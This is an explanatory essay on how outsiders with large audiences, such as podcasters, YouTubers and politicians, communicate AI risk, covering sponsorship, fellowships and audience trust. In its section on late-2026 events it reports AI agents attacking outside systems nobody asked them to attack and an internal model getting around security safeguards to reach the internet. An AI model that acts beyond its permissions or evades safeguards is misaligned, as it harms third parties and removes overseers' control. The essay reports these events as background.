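# How Outsiders with Large Audiences Talk About AI Safety, and How to Prepare the Public for Rapid Change

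## What the task is, and the ways it can go wrong

AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It covers misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack or design a biological weapon, and loss of control, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces one large part of the field, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Most academics considered the subject fringe until quite recently.

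For years the public heard little about AI safety. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, researchers and executives discussed it with each other and with the policymakers they could reach, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology they were worried about. Since 2025, science presenters, podcasters, entertainers and politicians from outside the field have begun to speak about it to far larger audiences, who came for something else. The task is to tell these audiences what advanced AI may do and leave them better prepared for it.

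### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This includes a future in which everybody survives but people no longer decide anything important. Mass layoffs or a wave of AI-written fraud could cause great misery without meeting this definition.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes the AI's effects, so the AI doesn't have to think like a person, and the change could be good or bad. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects both good and bad effects. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) discusses curing most major diseases and losing control of AI systems.

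A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known figures. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR records how long people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, then has models attempt the same set. Researchers can then find the task length at which a model succeeds, say, half the time. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that the model finishes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It does not mean that the model works for eight hours (it may need only minutes) or that it can do a day of anyone's job.

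Three more terms come from research on opinion and persuasion. Framing is choosing which aspect of a subject to put first and what to compare it with. A presenter can frame the same break-in by an AI agent as a story about careless companies or about runaway machines. Efficacy is a person's belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, and it can stay low even for a danger most of them say is real.

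### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider communicator is someone who speaks publicly about AI risk, has no career in AI, and gained a large audience through other subjects. For example, a science presenter might build a following with videos about biology or space and then make one about AI. Her audience trusts her for reasons unrelated to AI, and she has to rely on other people for expertise on AI.

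Amodei is harder to place because he is an insider with something close to an outsider's readership. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended to the business readers of Fortune. An essay like that reaches people who would never open a technical paper. Much like the presenter, Amodei has to explain an unfamiliar danger to people with no background in it, so advice about framing applies to him. Advice about borrowing expertise does not, because he has worked on AI since 2014 and his company sells it.

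The definition excludes a former AI lab employee who makes videos about AI, even if he has a million subscribers. His viewers came for AI and believe him because he worked at a lab. His credibility is therefore different from an outsider's, and he can lose it in different ways.

Outsiders can also become insiders. John Sherman spent decades in television and video production and, by his own account, knew nothing about AI until a couple of years ago, when he read a magazine article by Yudkowsky. He now heads the AI Risk Network.

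### Preparedness, and four ways to miss it

Preparedness means having expectations that fit the evidence, knowing which actions are useful, and trusting sources that deserve it. A communicator can fail to prepare people by causing alarm or complacency. Alarm is fear or urgency beyond what the evidence supports, or fear with nothing useful to do about it, so even an accurate warning can cause alarm. Complacency is less concern or preparation than the evidence supports.

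Whether a statement is alarmist or too reassuring depends on the evidence at the time. Amodei thinks calls to slow AI down "made little sense" in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world and there was little to learn from studying them. He now calls for a slowdown himself. A claim that was alarmist one year may be a fair summary three years later, and a reassurance can become outdated just as quickly.

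Preparing the public for rapid change can go wrong in four ways. People can misjudge how much will change, misjudge when, take mistaken actions, or misplace their trust.

The first way to go wrong is to overstate or understate the size of the change. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that test how efficiently a system picks up new skills. A presenter who offered that score as proof that machines can now learn whatever people can would have alarmed an audience without warrant. The score came from a run with special supporting software; with the benchmark's neutral software it was 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and the benchmark's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. A presenter can also make an audience complacent. The research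 group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met its standard for an employee. A presenter could fairly summarise that result as "AI still can't do this job", but couldn't use it to tell people that their jobs won't change, because the test measured whether a model could match a whole employee.

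A presenter can get timing wrong by turning a hedged guess into a date. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance, less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could appear. If a presenter drops those qualifications, some viewers will plan around a deadline, perhaps by leaving a degree or spending their savings. A presenter can also make viewers complacent. Someone who told programmers in 2022 that models could barely write a coherent line of code was right at the time, but Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, reckons that four years later models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

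The wrong action can be a crime. Transformer reported that Sherman once said on a podcast that the right response to the race between AI companies was to go to their laboratories and "burn them down". When the clips surfaced, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him, a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and police arrested a twenty-year-old who had written online about existential risk. The attack does not make any broadcaster responsible, and Transformer points out that decades of talk about the existential stakes of climate change produced little violence of this kind. But it does show why "do something" is poor advice. Complacency leads to less visible mistakes. For example, an office worker who is uneasy about his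 employer's new AI policy might hear from a favourite podcaster that the tools are toys, and never ask what the policy means for his job.

Trust in the source is slower to lose and harder to get back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, responds to Anthropic's latest warnings by saying that its writer has "heard this song since 2019". The post gives detailed reasons for doubt, but many people will ignore the next warning, whatever its merits, simply because they have heard so many urgent ones and seen no catastrophe. Presenters who reassure their audiences can lose trust in the same way. By August 2026, events had contradicted anyone who said that spring that AI agents broke into other people's computers only in films.

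### Why rapid change is a live question at the end of 2026

In November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes capabilities as growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites figures from The Information. If the rate held for a year, the length would grow about tenfold. The gains are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people when asked to score philosophical arguments.

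People disagree about how far the test results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own coding agents succeed on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Compared with a working week, that is a gap of ten times or more, though the ratio is rough because the two measures differ in tasks and scoring. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from similar data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He has a strong case about current ability. His case about the trend is weaker, because OpenAI's figure for the same class of task doubled in seven months, from 23% in March, and its figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. An audience that hears only the METR number will expect too much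 of this year's models, while one that hears only Naam's argument may be unprepared for next year's.

There is also evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR sent researchers into Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported the researchers' estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from using AI in research and development. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one reading.

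In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to the laboratories reached real outside systems without permission. In the most serious case, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, and wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August. OpenAI paused it again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

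The heads of both companies have since asked for limits. Amodei called for a slower pace in September. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay is due to a higher standard of security and alignment, and no incident prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people,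 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be ..." Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

AI company leaders had talked about risk for years, but a presenter who said that AI was moving too fast could expect the reply that the people building it saw no need to slow down. Now she can quote two of those people in support, so the claim no longer sounds fringe and her audience doesn't have to take her word for it.

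She can borrow only so much from them, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small, so a presenter who argues for a halt cannot cite him as an ally on that point. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

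The speakers also have a financial interest in what they announce. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The critic still believes that something did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A presenter who tells viewers about the six weeks can say that something moved, but should add that the dates come from Anthropic.

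## How outsiders came to speak about AI safety

Famous people with no career in AI have warned about it since at least 2014. In October of that year Elon Musk, then best known for cars and rockets, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like summoning a demon. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris gave a TED talk in 2016 on how hard it would be to keep control of machines smarter than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already taken the idea of existential risk from a circle of blogs to the New York Times bestseller list, as Transformer notes. Musk soon became an insider, helping to found OpenAI in 2015 and later starting his own AI company.

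In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful AI models for at least six months. Musk signed it. In May leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence public letter saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The YouTube channel Rational Animations later quoted that sentence at the start of a video. A presenter with no expertise could rely on it because it was short and its signatories were hard to dismiss.

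The shift to creators came in 2025 and 2026, and they reached AI safety by four routes. Some took it up unprompted, some invited AI researchers onto their shows, some went through a training programme, and some accepted a commission from a campaign group. Many have used more than one route.

### Why campaigners stopped relying on elites

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money helped people get jobs at AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The fear that publicity might start a race was reasonable, because Bostrom's book, written as a warning, helped move OpenAI's founders to start the company.

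By 2026, the quiet approach of meeting privately with officials faced organised opposition. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Private meetings have less influence against a fund of that size unless voters also care about AI safety. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

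Another reason, according to Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, was that too few people were explaining research on how AI can evade human control. He had left Anthropic to do such research and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, but after a couple of years he decided that there was now plenty of it. Video was also cheap. Mox, which later helped run a fellowship for creators, estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety video bought about 120 minutes of viewing, though that figure does not measure what anyone learned.

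Not everybody in the field welcomed the change. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that AI safety's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also expects such a movement to focus on issues such as data centres or child safety, leaving existential risk out of any resulting law. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First disagrees. He argues that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape what it passes.

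Existential risk has so far remained part of the populist agenda, at least on paper. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which directly addresses the concern Leicht thought a populist movement would lose. It is unclear whether a bill negotiated to win enough votes to pass would still address it.

### Taking up the subject unprompted

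Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* persuaded Casar that AI poses an existential risk. In it, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

Jess and Sophie, two Hollywood producers, were laid off early in the AI boom and began a podcast, Artificial Insanity, about coming to terms with the technology. By the time they appeared on a debate show about AI doom (Shapira, *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*), they had 30,000 followers across their accounts. That's a small following, but one of their clips, about ChatGPT's odd fixation on goblins, had reached a million views, and another, about a protest at an animation festival, had reached two million. They also said they had turned down AI sponsors while they were broke.

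A speaker who takes this route can tell her own story, so viewers who have lost work hear from someone in the same position. She also isn't repeating anyone else's message and can disagree with whoever she likes. For example, Sophie told Shapira, who argues that AI could well take over, that she expected people to die but did not expect AI to wipe everyone out.

The drawback is that nobody checks the speaker's claims before they go out. In the same conversation Sophie said that AI is making people dumber and that "no one's really disputing that", though plenty of people do. A producer with a scientific adviser would probably have cut the line. The first source a newcomer meets can also have too much influence. Casar and the television producer John Sherman both came to the subject through Yudkowsky, whose forecasts are among the most pessimistic in the field. Even sympathetic specialists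 have reservations about them. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that made a long video about the book, told its supporters that it didn't agree with everything in it. Someone who learns the subject from one author can easily adopt that author's certainty without knowing where other researchers would object.

### Hosting researchers as guests

A podcaster can avoid some of these mistakes by leaving the expertise to a guest. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a 2023 post, describes two early cases. On Harris's podcast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, speaking alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said he had become more worried about AI because companies were rushing products out, although he still doubted that language models were truly intelligent. Russ Roberts, who hosts the economics podcast EconTalk, had been highly sceptical of AI risk in earlier interviews, but according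 to the post he seemed "pretty much won over" after talking to the writer Erik Hoel. His audience is older, more conservative and less technical than the usual audience for discussions of AI. Regular listeners could hear a host they already trusted change his mind over several conversations, which probably persuades them more than a stranger's argument would.

Politicians can do much the same. In February 2026 Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute's offices in Berkeley. On 4 March he posted a video on X, writing that he had gone to Silicon Valley to ask "some of the leading AI experts" whether humanity was in danger. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile polemic, reproduces the post with a still of Yudkowsky speaking. Ladish also appeared in a viral video with Sanders. Yudkowsky and Ladish are both in *The AI Doc*, a documentary on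 the threat from advanced AI. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it, and the film is now on Netflix.

The host gains authority from the guests and can ask the naive questions that the audience would ask. But a short guest list can hide real disagreement among experts, and a viewer who takes "leading AI experts" at face value may assume that they agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. It cites no survey, and some experts who reject claims of "imminent" danger may still worry about the longer term.

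Hank Green, a science presenter and one of YouTube's best-known educators, interviews people who contradict each other. His guests on his personal channel have included critics of AI company hype, Sanders, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, all without sponsorship. He also tells viewers that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and that he is a very optimistic person. His audience gets a fairer picture of the dispute than one guest could give, but may come away thinking that nobody knows anything unless he explains which points the guests disagree on.

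### Training programmes

The best-known programme for creators is the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco. Its call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered eight weeks with flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production costs paid, plus sessions with established AI communicators. In return, 60% of what the fellows published during those weeks had to be about AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or catastrophe. The fellows included former climate activists and a creator who had recently moved to AI from BookTok, TikTok's book community. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London, talks about AI mainly in terms of work, to an audience that is about 70% women.

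*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Frame's founder, reports the results of Frame's first cohort. More than 150 people applied, and 11 took part from January to March 2026. They made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or roughly 27,000 views per piece. Afterwards, 60% of the participants received funding, contracts or partnerships from campaign and training groups, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk.

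ControlAI had also been one of the fellowship's partners from the start, according to a fundraising page on Manifund. The second cohort, which ran for ten weeks from 7 September, had even closer ties to AI safety organisations. *Meet the Fellows* lists 14 people, including a video journalist who has worked for the BBC and CNN, and shows several placements with AI safety groups. One fellow was to turn the Center for AI Safety's research into content for a mass audience. A creator in that position has excellent access to researchers but would obviously find it hard to criticise them.

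Plz Don't Kill Us took a looser approach. Throughout July 2026, nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in a converted hotel in Berkeley, and Yudkowsky's institute paid part of the cost. The creators had to post one short video a day or leave. The video could be about anything, as long as it wasn't negligently misinformed or needlessly cruel, and the organisers worked hard to convince people that it didn't have to mention AI. The organisers hoped some residents would build audiences and later choose to talk about AI.

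Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes the results of the residency. Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion, made a video about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most residents never went viral, but Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, drew more than 6 million views with a video and a follow-up about water use in data centres. He was debunking false claims made against AI, so the videos were hardly propaganda for the residency's hosts.

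In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, ratorthodox, one of the residency's two founders, says he expects its videos to be less careful on average than those of the established AI safety groups. He argues that reaching more people means saying less, and that content spreads when it makes people feel something, especially anger. Using an attractive presenter to get someone to watch an argument seems mostly fine to him, but using one to make the argument more convincing does not. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because viewers who like a presenter rarely judge the argument separately. He says he would correct a creator who misled people through carelessness and eventually disown one who kept doing it, and he has no tolerance for incitement to violence. He admits that the hardest cases are creators who mislead in ways that are complicated to prove, and he has no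 firm rule for them.

Training gives creators time, skills, friends in the business and researchers they can call. It also tends to bring their opinions into line with their hosts'. The residency's other rules were lax and it chose people with varied politics, yet Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of its videos and never saw one that argued against taking existential risk seriously. Ronny Fernandez, who ran the programme with the writer Aella, had told the reporter that he would encourage such a video. He had also foreseen that residents who thought the organisers were cool would have a reason to agree with them. Some residents may simply have found the arguments convincing. An outsider can't tell whether the arguments or the hosts swayed them, so a dozen creators reaching the same conclusion counts for less.

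### Commissions from campaign groups

ControlAI pays creators because they reach far more people than its own channel does. By its own figures, all the videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

A campaign can also build its own audience. 80,000 Hours did so with AI in Context, a channel built around documentary storytelling with high production values. Its first film passed 10 million views and another passed 3 million. But building a channel takes skill and patience, and those viewers had clicked on a video about AI. A sponsored episode of SciShow can also reach people who came for the science.

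The Future of Life Institute funds creators more broadly through a digital media accelerator it launched in 2025. It has since funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the videos that AI safety groups have backed don't mention the worst outcomes. They might instead explain how researchers measure the speed of AI progress, or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

Sponsors also differ in how much they shape a video. Rational Animations published the script of a video it made with ControlAI, and the script's origins are unusually clear. One of the channel's writers and Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, adapted it from a longer document called *The Compendium*, and ControlAI sent several rounds of comments. The script extrapolates from AI's progress between 2019 and 2025 to systems that can do any job on a computer, and then to what it calls incomprehensible machine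 gods. It acknowledges that the future could go differently, but calls extinction the default path and ends by directing viewers to ControlAI's website. The channel says it cared about the subject long before the collaboration, and there's no reason to doubt that.

A commission pays for research and animation that a small channel could not afford. When it distorts the result, it usually does so by omission. The Rational Animations script answers the objections that AI isn't really thinking and that progress will hit a wall, but it offers little to a viewer who accepts rapid progress and doubts that it leads to extinction. A sponsor who wanted support for a slowdown would have no reason to ask for a section on that doubt.

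Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, described a more intrusive offer in September 2026. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a high fee to tell her viewers that AI will kill us. The firm had already chosen which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. Her account is the only evidence of the offer, so it shows that such offers can happen but not how common they are. She also said other people pay creators to be optimistic about AI.

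### Outsiders who call AI overhyped

Some outsiders with large audiences think the danger, or the technology itself, is exaggerated. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, has built a following for his newsletter and his podcast Better Offline by arguing that generative AI is a financial bubble. The comedian Adam Conover released a video in 2023 called "A.I. is B.S." and has hosted academic critics of the industry on his podcast. They came to the subject in the same ways as the people who warn about extinction. Zitron started unprompted, and Conover relies on guests for expertise.

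These commentators contradict companies that make money from big claims, so an audience that distrusts those companies is inclined to believe the commentators. Their typical mistake is to treat a commercial judgement as a technical one. A company can be worth far less than investors paid and still own a model that can break into other people's computers. Marcus avoided this mistake on Harris's podcast, where he said he thought less of the technology than its makers did but still worried about it.

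Sceptics of this kind and people who promote AI both make fun of "doomers", but the promoters think AI is powerful and want less regulation of it. They also have financial backing. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that companies or lobby groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles that favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, treats the payments as alleged. Model Republic also has a side in the dispute, because it belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies and took in one of Frame's second group of fellows.

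In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked several anonymous accounts to Leading the Future. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", posted ordinary jokes until Leading the Future's sister group began to campaign in public, then switched to AI. The pro-AI side also offers training. a16z, the investment firm that helped to fund Leading the Future, runs the eight-week *New Media Fellowship* (2026), which takes 65 people at a time, nearly six times as many as Frame's first cohort. It covers storytelling about technology in general, so it isn't an exact counterpart to Frame.

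### Politicians, churches and celebrities

The widest alliance formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of policy priorities that includes keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said the people behind it include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Sanders. He called it the only issue on which those four are fighting for the same thing. The organisations that endorsed the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

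Most of them have their own reasons. A teachers' union may worry about classrooms and an actors' union about digital copies of its members. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The campaign group Ekō collects public signatures for the same declaration, and its *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) presents it chiefly as a fight against billionaires. It also directs readers to coverage of Pope Leo's first encyclical, published in May 2026, which warned about AI's risks to humanity. Catholics, trade unionists and Bannon listeners can therefore all hear about AI from someone they already follow.

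Some celebrities joined the public debate by signing the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed it, as did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it.

A year later the creators had their own campaign. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements, and features Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt. The Center for AI Safety supported the launch on 3 October, and in the same few weeks helped run a songwriting contest about life with AI and a retreat for people from Hollywood. Team Human advertises more than 300 million subscribers.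 Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts subscriptions, so a person who follows four of the channels is counted four times, and that following a channel doesn't mean supporting its petition. The creators took no money for joining, although the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos on the subject.

These documents contain different demands. Someone can want companies to be accountable but oppose any slowdown, or want a slowdown but think a ban goes too far. A presenter who tells an audience that Bannon and Sanders agree about AI should say what they agree on. With that detail, the coalition is good evidence that concern about AI crosses party lines, but it isn't evidence that extinction is likely, since few of the signatories have any special knowledge of that.

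### Does the money polarise policy?

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the large sums going to opposing camps have already done harm by turning a policy question into a choice of sides. Policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to push back against. She argues that this weakens the response to AI when its effects on civil rights need more attention. She does not object to alliances, and her own organisation endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

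Miotti defends ControlAI's spending by citing a "massive awareness gap with the public". People get much of their information from creators, so a group that wants to inform them has to reach them through creators. This is a good reason to work with creators, but it doesn't answer Hickok's point, because a campaign can inform the public and also divide policymakers.

Events since they spoke partly support each of them. According to Hashim and Irwin, AI safety funds have become a major force in American elections, while Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Both camps now spend heavily on politicians, which is the contest Hickok described. Suspicion has also grown. In September, Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026) found people on the left and the right accusing the AI companies of stirring up fear so they could write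 the rules themselves. It also found conspiracy theories about a coordinated media campaign.

Voters look less divided than the funders. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that large majorities in both parties support immediate government action on AI. Shor also found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that September as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues. The jump followed the Hugging Face break-in and then the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Creators may have helped by making the subject familiar, but the timing suggests that news from inside the AI companies did more to close Miotti's gap that week than any sponsored video.

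## Keeping the audience's trust when money is involved

Campaign groups and AI investors pay creators because people tend to trust a presenter they know, even on a subject she has never studied. Taking the money can damage that trust.

### Why people believe a familiar presenter

In the 1940s and 1950s the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz, with colleagues, argued that the mass media reach many people indirectly, through a "two-step flow of communication". Ideas pass from newspapers and broadcasts to opinion leaders, such as a union organiser or a church minister, and from them to everybody else. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, argue that online creators now play this role. A science presenter who reads an AI company's safety report and explains it in ten minutes is an opinion leader in this sense, although, unlike the union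 organiser, she doesn't know her audience personally.

A creator's viewers may feel that they know her. Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship, a lasting attachment to a media figure who doesn't return it. Creators strengthen it by talking directly to the camera, answering comments and showing their homes. Viewers who feel this attachment are more likely to accept the creator's choice of facts without checking it.

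People judge whether a speaker is competent and whether she is honest. An outsider has little claim to competence on AI. Years of careful videos about volcanoes suggest that she handles sources well, but not that she understands language models. Her advantage is that she seems honest, because she has no apparent stake in the argument. Payment therefore threatens her credibility more than an expert's. If she looks bought, her audience loses its main reason to listen to her about AI, whereas a computer scientist who takes a fee still has expertise to offer.

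### An experiment with creators

Chmel, Kim, Marshall and their co-authors ran the best available test of how much creators persuade. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and randomly assigned most of them to follow five new creators from August to December 2024. One group got progressive creators who mostly covered politics. A second got creators who mostly posted about topics like food, fashion or history, and occasionally made an educational video with a progressive slant. A third got creators who almost never discussed politics. The remaining participants received either fortnightly texts and emails making similar progressive points, or nothing. The researchers surveyed everyone at the start, shortly before the presidential election and in January 2025.

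Recommending the creators had only a modest effect on viewing, so the main results come from participants who could also earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the videos. These participants watched roughly 11 to 15 videos by each creator. The quizzes asked about non-political details so that the questions wouldn't teach anyone about politics.

Following either kind of progressive creator moved people's policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with following the non-political ones. If 100 people were lined up by how liberal they are, a shift of that size would move someone in the middle about four places. Part of the gap came from the comparison group moving to the right, probably because the quizzes got them using social media more at a time when right-leaning content was doing well. When they had money to donate in January, people who had followed progressive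 creators still favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about ten percentage points more than the comparison group did. The researchers consider these effects larger than those of typical campaign outreach or partisan media. People who followed the political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. But the researchers found no evidence that either kind of creator made people more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways.

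Participants who followed the political creators were 19 percentage points more likely to answer questions about current news correctly just before the election, and those who followed the mostly non-political creators gained about half as much. People who followed the non-political creators or got the messages also improved, so the gains weren't all due to the progressive videos.

The most useful finding for outsiders is that creators who rarely discussed politics changed policy views at least as much as political creators did, even though about 20% of their videos touched on politics, compared with 77% for the political creators. Chmel and colleagues conclude that each of their political videos probably persuaded far more. Participants also rated these creators as more informative and trustworthy, and the people who felt most connected to their creators changed their minds most. By analogy,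 one video about AI from a biology channel might persuade more than one from a channel that covers only AI.

That analogy needs some caution. The researchers did not randomly vary how often the same creator discussed politics, so the per-video comparison could reflect other differences between the creators. Participants had only just been introduced to the creators and were paid to watch. Two of the researchers came from the Better Internet Initiative, which runs the programme that supplied the mostly non-political creators, although they had no access to the data. The assigned topics also did not include AI.

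Followers may also react badly when a creator takes up a subject they didn't come for. Chmel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and York, which found that loyal followers drew away from influencers who suddenly turned political after the Israel–Hamas war began. A presenter who moves from cooking to the risk of human extinction would probably lose some viewers, and might do better to introduce the subject gradually.

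The Better Internet Initiative paid the trusted creators in this experiment below-market rates to make around ten fact-checked videos over a year. Its partner organisations supplied information, and a manager gave feedback on every supported video. The creators picked their issues from its list, used their own words and could post what they liked elsewhere as long as it was accurate. Payment and editorial feedback evidently don't rule out trust, but the experiment didn't vary what viewers knew about the payments, so it can't show whether knowing would have changed their minds.

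### What a presenter should settle before taking the money

A presenter often needs to know more than the sponsor's name. She may know that a nonprofit wants a video but not who funds it. If the nonprofit won't tell her, she can't tell her audience, and that is reason enough to turn the job down.

Trust also depends on who controls the script. It is reasonable to let a specialist group check a draft for errors, since it may catch mistakes that a general presenter would miss. Rational Animations went much further when it let the head of ControlAI help write a script. Publishing the script's origins let viewers judge that arrangement.

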